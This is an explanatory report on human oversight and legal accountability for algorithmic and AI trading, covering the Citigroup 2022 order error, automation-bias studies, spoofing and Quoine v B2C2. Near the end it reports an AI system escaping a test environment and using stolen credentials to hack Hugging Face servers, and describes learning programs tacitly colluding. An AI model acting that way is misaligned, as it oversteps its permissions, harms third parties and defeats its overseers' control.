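The weaknesses mostly concerned the people who ran and oversaw the algorithms. At some firms, compliance staff did not know enough about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively, and some did not understand the firm's controls well. Some inventories did not specify who was approved to operate each algorithm, which could delay the response in an emergency. Some firms had not clearly documented who was responsible for the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6, including the training of compliance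 staff.

The FCA also found that some firms relied on a few people to investigate large numbers of alerts about possible market abuse. These alerts are usually less urgent than a runaway program, but the finding suggests that firms may buy monitoring software without hiring enough people to respond to its alerts.

The FCA's published review is limited as evidence. It refers to "some", "many" and "most" firms without giving numbers, and in a sample of ten, "some" could mean two or three. The FCA worked largely from documents that the firms had written about themselves. It reported nothing specific about kill switches or how long staff took to respond to real-time alerts, so the review cannot show whether the monitoring that Article 16 requires would work in an emergency. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, disclosed that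 the FCA had used attestations (a firm's formal confirmation that it is meeting a requirement) with two of the firms.

In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU, after a mistaken order at Citigroup set off the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading and risk management, but practices often differed and were not always robust. It does not give the number of firms examined or the share that fell short.

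ESMA's 2026 briefing sets out more detailed expectations in response to these findings. For example, a firm that splits a large order should check each small order and keep a running total, so that a program stuck in a loop cannot exceed the original order. Knight's router lacked this kind of check in 2012. National supervisors are likely to use the briefing when they inspect firms.

### AI in trading

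MiFID II and RTS 6 apply to trading algorithms however they work, but neither specifically addresses AI. In its briefing, ESMA describes firms that use neural networks, generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". It asks firms to account for the risks of these signals when they design pre-trade controls. A limit on order size works the same way whatever produced the signal, but the right limit may be harder to choose if the firm cannot predict how the model will react to unusual news.

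ESMA also asks national supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their yearly self-assessments. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA concludes from this rule that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This goes further than the rule, because a compliance officer can have a general understanding of a neural network, including its data and purpose, without being able to explain why it made a particular trade.

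The difficulty of interpreting a program's behaviour matters most during an alarm. The trader in the Amsterdam example could recognise the fault by comparing two prices, because the program followed a simple rule. If a neural network had weighed several hundred inputs, the trader might have been unable to tell within seconds whether the buying was a mistake. It would then be safer to stop the program first and investigate afterwards, and the firm could write this into its kill switch policy.

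ESMA is clearer than FINRA about models that change without new code. It says it would be good practice to consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14* of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system's supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it.

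Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve what the system does. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border work.

AI trading systems do not currently fall under Article 14 because, according to ESMA, the Act does not treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. ESMA adds that the list is subject to annual review and that a trading system intended to interact directly with people may have to meet the Act's transparency rules. Those rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation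 of the EU AI Act*.

The oversight duty does not yet apply to the uses on the list either. It was due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards were late. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

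If the EU added trading to the list, requiring a stop button would change little, since RTS 6 already requires firms to have a kill switch and people to monitor trading. The bigger change would be for companies that sell AI trading systems. RTS 6 makes the trading firm responsible for understanding software it has bought, and the FCA found that some firms using other companies' algorithms had a poor technical understanding of how they were developed. Article 14 would require the seller to supply a system that the firm's staff could understand and oversee.

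## Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell $58 million of European shares but sent orders worth $196 billion to the firm's algorithmic trading system. The trader typed the order, checked its size, overrode the warnings and clicked to confirm. The case is therefore a useful test of human approval, although the same person entered and approved the order. The fullest accounts are the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup settled with both regulators, so no tribunal tested their findings.

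### From $58 million to $444 billion

That morning, a bank holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares in many countries. The trader planned to hedge part of Citigroup's European exposure to the index by selling a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for working out the basket was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order management system.

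PTE accepted the size of a basket either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. One unit of the index, which covered Europe without the UK, was worth about $7,700, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price. The price feed was down that morning, so PTE used a price of −1 and the field displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who was expecting to see 58 million, clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

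| Time (a.m.) | What happened | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 8:54 | The trader enters a basket of 349 stock orders. | $444 billion |
| 8:56 | PTE's automatic blocks stop 58 orders. The trader overrides the other warnings and confirms the rest. | $248 billion stopped, $196 billion sent on |
| 8:56:40 | The algorithmic trading system, CitiSmart, rejects seven orders. An execution algorithm starts to sell the other 284. | $7 billion rejected, $189 billion accepted |
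| 8:56:40 to 9:10:30 | CitiSmart suspends 242 orders that have begun to trade. | $163 billion suspended |
| 9:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position in a risk system. | $800 million short and growing |
| 9:10:30 | The trader cancels the remaining orders. | $1.4 billion sold |

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the rest of the day in line with each stock's usual trading volume, so by 9:10 it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion. But within five minutes of the first sales, European shares outside the UK were just over 4% below their previous close. The drop lasted a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA says only that the fall "coincided" with the trades, but $1.4 billion of unplanned sales on a holiday morning is a likely cause.

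### A window with 711 warnings

PTE listed hard blocks in the same window as soft blocks, which the trader could override. On May 2 the window, headed "Trade Limit Warning", held 711 messages, 65 for hard blocks and 646 for soft ones. It showed only 18 lines at a time. At two seconds a line, the trader would have needed almost 24 minutes to read them all.

The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all". One click on the first option dismissed all 646 soft warnings, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll down before clicking. The trader overrode the warnings without reading the full list.

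The message about the basket's total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million, should have been the most useful of the 711, but it was at the bottom of the list and did not give the total. Because the price feed was down, it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" was the system's term for a basket's total value.)

Still, one of the other messages, read carefully, would probably have given the trader good reason to stop. The intended basket averaged about $166,000 a stock, but most of the soft warnings concerned orders for a single stock that exceeded $50 million or 30% of its average daily trading volume.

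The trader's acceptance of the next window is harder to excuse. Headed "Final Trade Confirmation", the window contained a short table with the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The value was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, but the trader clicked "OK". The FCA criticises the design of the first window at length but does not explain why the trader accepted the figure in the second. The trader may have clicked out of habit, or may have felt sure of the size after checking it once. The orders reached CitiSmart less than a minute after the first window appeared.

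There is some evidence that dismissing warnings was a habit on this desk. The PRA describes an incident in November 2020 in which a trader closed a PTE warning about price limits and sent the orders anyway. The warning was accurate, because a software change had wrongly applied price limits to the firm's own trades, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss. The trader said the warning window appeared frequently because of issues with market data and price limits.

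In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors also reported that, in the region that included London, nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks, the warnings left to their judgment, in PTE and another system. The auditors warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market.

### What the automatic controls stopped

The automatic controls blocked or suspended more than 90% of the $444 billion, but those in London had serious gaps.

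| Control | Setting on May 2, 2022 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on each stock order | $2 billion or 200 million shares | Stopped 58 orders |
| Hard limit on a basket's total value | None in London, $4 billion in New York | Would have stopped the whole basket |
| Hard limit relative to a stock's average daily volume | 95%, but not for orders sent to algorithms | Would have stopped every order |
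| Suspension when a stock's price moves too far | 15% | Suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion |
| Three other suspension controls in CitiSmart | Various, including a limit on message rates | Suspended most of the 242 orders |

A $2 billion limit on each stock is a poor substitute for a limit on the basket, because 349 orders just below it would add up to almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a basket limit since May 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. Staff had also loosened the price control from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

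Within two weeks Citigroup had added a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit on each stock to $250 million, returned the price control to 5% and extended the volume limit to orders sent to algorithms. None of the changes the FCA lists required a second person to approve large baskets.

These limits would have stopped the order of May 2, but they would not stop every typing mistake. If a trader adds a zero and creates a $580 million basket, it falls below the $4 billion limit and, at an average of $1.7 million a stock, probably below the others as well. Only the $100 million soft limit would catch it, and the trader can override that, so somebody has to read the warning. Citigroup could lower the hard limit, but that would block some large baskets that clients want.

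### The desks that were monitoring

Human monitoring did no better than human approval. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The alerts arrived about as fast as RTS 6 requires, but nobody acted on them.

The team that normally watched these alerts was on scheduled leave and short of staff, with one position vacant for a year despite attempts to fill it. At 8:48, eight minutes before the order, it had handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually monitored clients' orders. That desk did not pass on the 284 alerts, although its screen linked them to a single trader. As the market fell, the desk answered clients' questions about the drop, called other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. It learned from a senior manager that the orders were Citigroup's own only after the trader had cancelled them.

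A second team monitored for disorderly markets, but its system had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received. At 9:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, the team e-mailed the Electronic Execution desk. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake partly by luck, after opening a risk system at 9:07 to check whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system showed a short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of $1.075 billion. Cancelling the orders took three and a half minutes and several attempts. Judging by its average pace, the algorithm sold roughly another $350 million of shares in that time. If the monitoring desk had got the trader to cancel within two minutes of the alerts, the total sold would have been about $200 million.

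The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The German regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German unit €12.975 million (BaFin, 2024). That unit had outsourced monitoring of its algorithms to London but remained responsible for it, according to Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024).

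In the PRA's view, the trader's typing error was the immediate cause, but the firm's controls should have prevented the basket from reaching the market. The FCA also treated the warning window as a control the firm had a duty to design well. A firm that relies on human approval must therefore give the person approving a fair chance of noticing a mistake.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

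The trader's first click, on "Execute", resembles automation bias, because the trader trusted a wrong figure even though correct ones were on the same screen. The second click, which overrode 646 warnings at once, looks more like alert fatigue, in which people who see many unimportant warnings stop reading them. Most of the recent research on both comes from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

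A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors were given advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases. They averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The effect on the three flawed cases was presumably larger, since the advice on the other three was sound.

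Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice. Neither measures how the doctors would have done with no advice, so part of each gap may reflect help from correct suggestions.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment outside medicine. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, which they could find by comparing two numbers, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition. A small bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference.

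Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected slightly fewer suggestions than the others. Trading software should therefore not make it more work to stop an order than to send it. At Citigroup, sending and cancelling each took one click, but a trader who cancelled would presumably have had to build the basket again. ESMA advises making traders retype an order's details before overriding a soft block, which puts the extra work on the riskier choice.

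Hospital staff have long dismissed warnings too. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* summarises research in which doctors and other staff overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, depending on the health system. The review also describes a large medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, which staff accepted more readily.

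A high override rate does not prove that people are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message. If 44 of 48 alerts are unimportant, a doctor is right to override those 44. The danger is that the doctor will also override the other four.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

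A rule that requires human oversight may do harm if people often miss a machine's mistakes, because it can make a bad system look safe. Green (2021) makes this argument about the public sector in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. The paper surveys 41 policy documents on algorithms that governments use, for example to advise judges on which defendants to release. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision, which is close to human approval.

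Green first objects that most evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Explaining how the algorithm works does not reliably help. Automation bias persists after training and instructions to verify the output, so the awareness of this bias that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to promote may not be enough.

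The second objection, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a person will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject. When it causes harm, the blame falls on the frontline employee who accepted its output rather than on the leaders who chose it. Green would instead require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

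The Citigroup case supports part of this argument. London had a limit on the total value of a basket, but a trader could dismiss it with a click. Such a limit could reassure managers without protecting the firm, though the regulators did not find that London lacked a hard limit for this reason. Green's point about blame fits less well, since the regulators fined the firm for how it had set up its controls. Financial firms' duty to supervise makes it difficult for them to blame only an employee.

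The best reply to Green is that people may perform better in their own jobs than in many of the experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, but found a much weaker effect. Several of the other six recruited online workers, who had no stake in the outcome and good reason to finish quickly. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

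Better warnings may also help. In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT that contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice, based on ratings from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9 points, but it suggests that a single clear signal for each decision can improve people's judgment.

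This reply weakens Green's first objection more than the second. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts doing something close to their usual work, and they still followed many bad suggestions. Even if human oversight works in some settings, a legislator who requires it everywhere assumes it works in all of them. Green's demand for evidence in each case still stands, and the studies that favour human oversight are the kind of evidence Green asks for.

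### How far the research applies to trading desks

Little of this research involves traders. Benedicto, Madaleno and Botelho, in *Trading robots and financial markets trading solutions*, reported that they knew of no laboratory experiments on cognitive biases in people who work with trading programs. In the closest study, *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), participants in an experimental market could run trading programs while also trading by hand. Prices strayed from the assets' value as far and as often as when people traded only by hand. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* adds that the early periods had flash crashes, which did not occur with manual trading alone. The experiment tested how the whole market behaved, so it provides little evidence on whether a trader would notice one faulty order.

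Traders could be better or worse at noticing errors than the people in the medical studies. They can lose their firm's money and perhaps their jobs, and they see prices react within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But traders have much less time. The doctors in the 2025 trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each case, while the Citigroup trader dealt with two warning windows in under a minute.

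Errors are also rarer on a trading desk than in the experiments on doctors. In the main test of those experiments, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong, so an attentive participant had a fair chance of becoming suspicious. A trader may confirm hundreds of sound orders before a bad one appears, which probably makes the bad one harder to notice. If so, the experiments understate the problem.

The findings on alert fatigue probably apply best here because PTE, like the hospital systems, produced frequent warnings, many of them apparently unimportant, which a busy person could dismiss with one click. But nobody knows how often Citigroup's traders overrode the warnings, or how often they were right to, because the firm did not monitor overrides in London.

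Results from Beck and colleagues suggest that human approval will catch some kinds of errors better than others. A trader who sees one correct total has a good chance of spotting an order thousands of times too large, despite what happened on May 2. A flaw in a strategy's logic is more like the errors that participants caught 31% of the time, because to catch it the trader has to understand what the program should have done.

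A trading firm could use the method of these trials to test its own approvals. It could mix a few deliberately faulty orders with ordinary ones in a test system and count how many of the faulty ones its traders stop. If the traders knew about the test, they would probably be more careful than usual, so the firm would learn more from a poor result than from a good one.

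## Whose intent counts when a program trades

The Citigroup trader made an honest mistake, and the regulators could fine the firm without proving otherwise, but fraud usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, known as scienter. Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, the main US anti-fraud provision for securities, requires scienter, which can be an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, or recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. Some other anti-fraud provisions, in the Securities Act of 1933, require only negligence.

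The scienter requirement protects honest traders, because the same order can be lawful or fraudulent depending on its purpose. A trader who cancels a large order after half a second may have reacted to news, or may never have wanted it to be filled.

Courts judge a company's intent by looking at the people who act for it, but automation separates those people from the trades. A programmer may write instructions in March that produce an order in May, in conditions nobody considered. That delay hardly matters if the instructions were deceptive from the start, but it matters much more if the program develops its own strategy by learning from data. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes how difficult it is to prove intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern without human direction.

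### Coscia's decoy orders

On November 3, 2015, a Chicago jury found the high-frequency trader Michael Coscia guilty of spoofing and commodities fraud, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog. His was the first conviction under the US ban on spoofing, and his appeal produced the first guidance on the ban from a federal appeals court (Cleary Gottlieb, 2017). Congress had enacted the ban in 2010 as part of the law on commodities and futures. That law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

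The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the opinion that upheld the conviction, explains how the scheme worked. Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks from August 2011. They placed a small order at the price he wanted, then much larger orders on the other side of the market to push the price towards it. One round in copper futures went like this:

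| Step | Small order | Large orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | Offer 5 contracts at $3.2755 a pound, above the market | Bids at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750 | The price rises and the 5 contracts sell at $3.2755 |
| Buy back | Bid for 5 contracts at $3.2750 | Offers of 184 contracts in total, at $3.2770 and then $3.2765 | The price falls and Coscia buys 5 contracts at $3.2750 |

The programs cancelled the large orders once the small ones had traded, and each round took about two-thirds of a second. A standard copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the gain was $62.50. Coscia's programs repeated the process tens of thousands of times in various markets, placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million.

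Much of the deception worked on other programs, which treated the large orders as signs of real supply or demand. Jeremiah Park, who designed Coscia's software, understood that Coscia wanted "a reaction from the other algorithms". A witness from the trading firm Citadel testified that the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with him, which is too little time for anyone to read the orders.

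### How the design proved intent

To convict Coscia of spoofing, prosecutors had to prove that he intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He had not typed them himself, so much of the evidence came from the design of his programs. Park testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to pump the market. The programs cancelled a large order after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, when the small order had traded completely, or when any part of the large order traded.

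That last rule is especially damaging because someone who wants to buy 50 contracts is normally pleased to get the first ten, but Coscia's software responded by withdrawing the rest. The small orders had no such rule. When CFTC staff asked him about the difference, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the small orders carried less risk, which is true but does not explain why he placed the large ones.

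The trading records supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did.

Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could trade with them and some people did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court replied that lawful traders cancel orders because of something that happens after they place them, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to be filled.

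This distinction is hard to apply because a market maker's program may also cancel quotes within milliseconds, and may withdraw the rest of a quote after a partial trade to limit its risk. The court accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but the jury had the designer's testimony, the cancellation rules and the trading records, which all indicated spoofing. Coscia received a three-year prison sentence.

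### Trades at 250 times the market rate

Coscia's programs did what he wanted, but in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades in Singapore, two companies' programs traded on terms that nobody had planned. The case concerned contract law rather than fraud, but it also depended on a state of mind. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a contract can fail if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and acted unconscionably.

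*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal decision, concerned a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. Quoine's own program accounted for about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the failure was switched off.

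Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. On the night of April 19, the shortage distorted Quoine's calculation of whether two customers could repay ether they had borrowed. Its software classified them as unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally based its prices on other orders on the exchange. When there were too few, the program offered to sell ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written this fallback into the code.

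B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's software spent roughly 3,000 on its behalf because it did not check Pulsar's balance. A credit limit like those in the US Market Access Rule would have blocked most of this.

Nobody at either company knew about the trades until the next day. Quoine then reversed them, and B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms that made completed trades irreversible.

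### What Boonen knew, and when

B2C2 won its contract claim by four votes to one. The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Such a program does only what its programmer wrote it to do, so the court looked at the programmer's state of mind.

The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. It considered his knowledge and intent from when he wrote the code until the trades. A programmer who wrote the code innocently, but later discovered a fault and left the program running to exploit it, could therefore still lose.

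The trial judge found that Boonen had included the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in extreme conditions. He had lowered it twice, first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered forced purchases for customers with loans. The judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. The morning after the trades, Boonen e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the e-mail showed only what he knew by then.

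The majority also held that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. The programs had set the contract price as they were designed to, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority's test almost impossible to satisfy, because a programmer would have to foresee the particular breakdown or believe that every possible trade at the fallback price must be a mistake. He thought computers should serve people rather than control them, and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances of the trades. Boonen recognised a breakdown as soon as he saw the trades, so Mance would have let Quoine cancel them.

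Mance's test gives the fairer result here, since B2C2 gained about 3,080 bitcoin from someone else's oversight. It would be harder to apply to a price 30% above the market on a volatile night. The majority could also say that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. Reversing trades can affect other people too. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin, although B2C2 did not rely on this.

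The majority's approach can reward a lack of thought. It helped B2C2 that Boonen had not considered in any detail how his fallback price might come into use. The words "should have known" limit this advantage, but a programmer who had written a careful memo about the danger might have been in a worse position. The duty to supervise instead penalises firms that fail to consider how their programs could go wrong.

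The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses whose mental state matters when a non-deterministic AI system makes the contract with no person involved at the time.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Suppose Coscia had told a learning program only to make as much money as possible, and it had learned to place decoy orders by trial and error. The trading records might look the same, but no designer could testify about a decoy, and the program might contain no readable rules for cancelling orders. Prosecutors could show what the program did but would struggle to show that anyone intended it, at least until someone at the firm noticed the pattern and let it continue.

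Experiments by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji suggest that learning programs can also reach harmful results together. The researchers simulated a market in which a few speculators know more about an asset's value than everyone else. Other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker adjusts the price to demand. The speculators are reinforcement learning programs, which try different orders, record the profits and increasingly repeat the most profitable ones. They cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

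A simplified example shows what two trading programs could gain by cooperating. Programs A and B have information that a share priced at $10 is worth $11. The price rises by one cent for every 100 shares they buy in total, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

| | A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $10.50 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
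| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $10.67 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Only B holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | $10.63 | $1,406 | $938 |

Both earn more if both hold back, but each could earn still more by buying extra while the other holds back, so economists would normally expect them to compete. In the experiments, however, the programs learned to react less strongly to their information and kept their profits above the competitive level. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey that summarises the work, reports that this made prices less informative and reduced liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price much. In the example, holding back leaves the share at $10.50, further from its true value of $11.

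The programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish overbuying. If the price suggested that another program had bought too much, they traded aggressively for a while, so that buying extra cost more in later rounds than it gained at first. According to the survey, this happened only when prices were not too efficient and the speculators' information advantage was not too large.

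The researchers call the other mechanism "artificial stupidity". The programs share a bias in how they learn, so they make the same kind of mistake. For instance, a program might try a large order, lose money through bad luck and rarely try one again. If every program learns this way, they all trade too cautiously and their joint profits rise. No program threatens another, and the effect persists even in efficient markets.

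Calvano and colleagues (2020) had earlier found punishment among programs that set prices for competing sellers. In both settings the programs reached the result without an agreement. An investigator looking for a conspiracy would find no messages between the firms and, with artificial stupidity, no threat either.

### From the simulation to the market

These experiments show that collusive profits can arise without human intent, but not that this is happening on any exchange. Programs in a simulation can practise against the same opponents under stable rules for as long as the researchers like, while on a real exchange, rivals change their software and new firms enter. A developer who noticed that A could make $1,406 instead of $1,250 would also have good reason to make it trade more.

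Training time may be less of an obstacle than it once seemed. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work by Frick in which a more modern learning method reached above-competitive prices after much less training than the simple method common in earlier studies. That result concerns sellers' prices, so it is only indirect evidence about trading.

Similar software could also make the problem worse. Markets cope fairly well with traders' independent errors because many of them cancel out. According to the survey, learning agents may all make the same errors if they use the same model or have learned from similar data. Thousands of customers who use the same language model might therefore trade too cautiously, or too eagerly, at the same time.

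Researchers can test whether programs punish each other by forcing one to deviate from its usual strategy and observing whether the others retaliate, as Hettich did with pricing programs. High profits alone do not show this. A trading firm could run a similar test before using a new program. The result would matter legally, because a firm that had seen its program punish rivals could hardly deny knowing about it.

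### The search for a substitute

Hall (2026), a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, argues in the article series *Agentic AI and securities law* that securities law "rests on the ability to attribute conduct to human actors". It is difficult to attribute conduct to a person when an AI agent pursues a goal for a long time on its own.

The problem became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped a testing environment. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that the system used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtain information for its task. Some legal experts think any criminal case would face an extremely high burden, since there is no evidence that OpenAI designed the system to hack. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities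 Markets*, Hall asks whether anything could substitute for scienter if a similar incident occurred in finance.

The main candidates differ in what a regulator would have to prove.

| Basis of liability | What the regulator must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to supervise | The firm's controls were unreasonable | Many users of trading programs are not broker-dealers |
| Recklessness in deployment | Someone ignored an obvious danger when releasing the program or leaving it running | Firms may avoid looking for dangers |
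| Strict liability | The program did something prohibited, whatever anyone knew | Careful firms are liable too, and manipulation is hard to define without intent |

Liability for poor supervision requires the least change, because FINRA's Rule 3110 and the Market Access Rule already apply without proof of intent. A regulator can examine a firm's tests, limits and alerts instead of anyone's motives. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a student note from Georgetown's law school, argues that existing law only partly covers the insider-trading risks of AI and urges financial institutions to adopt policies and procedures specifically for AI.

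The Exchange Act's own charge of failure to supervise would be less useful, since there may be no underlying violation if nobody intended the manipulation. The rules also apply mainly to broker-dealers, so they may not cover a hedge fund or private investor whose program manipulates a market.

**Recklessness.** Cline (2026), in a comment on possible US rules for prediction markets, calls the problem an "intent gap" and argues for "upstream scienter", which implies looking for the guilty state of mind earlier, among the people who design or deploy a program. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made a similar argument to Tucker about AI hacks. He compared a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

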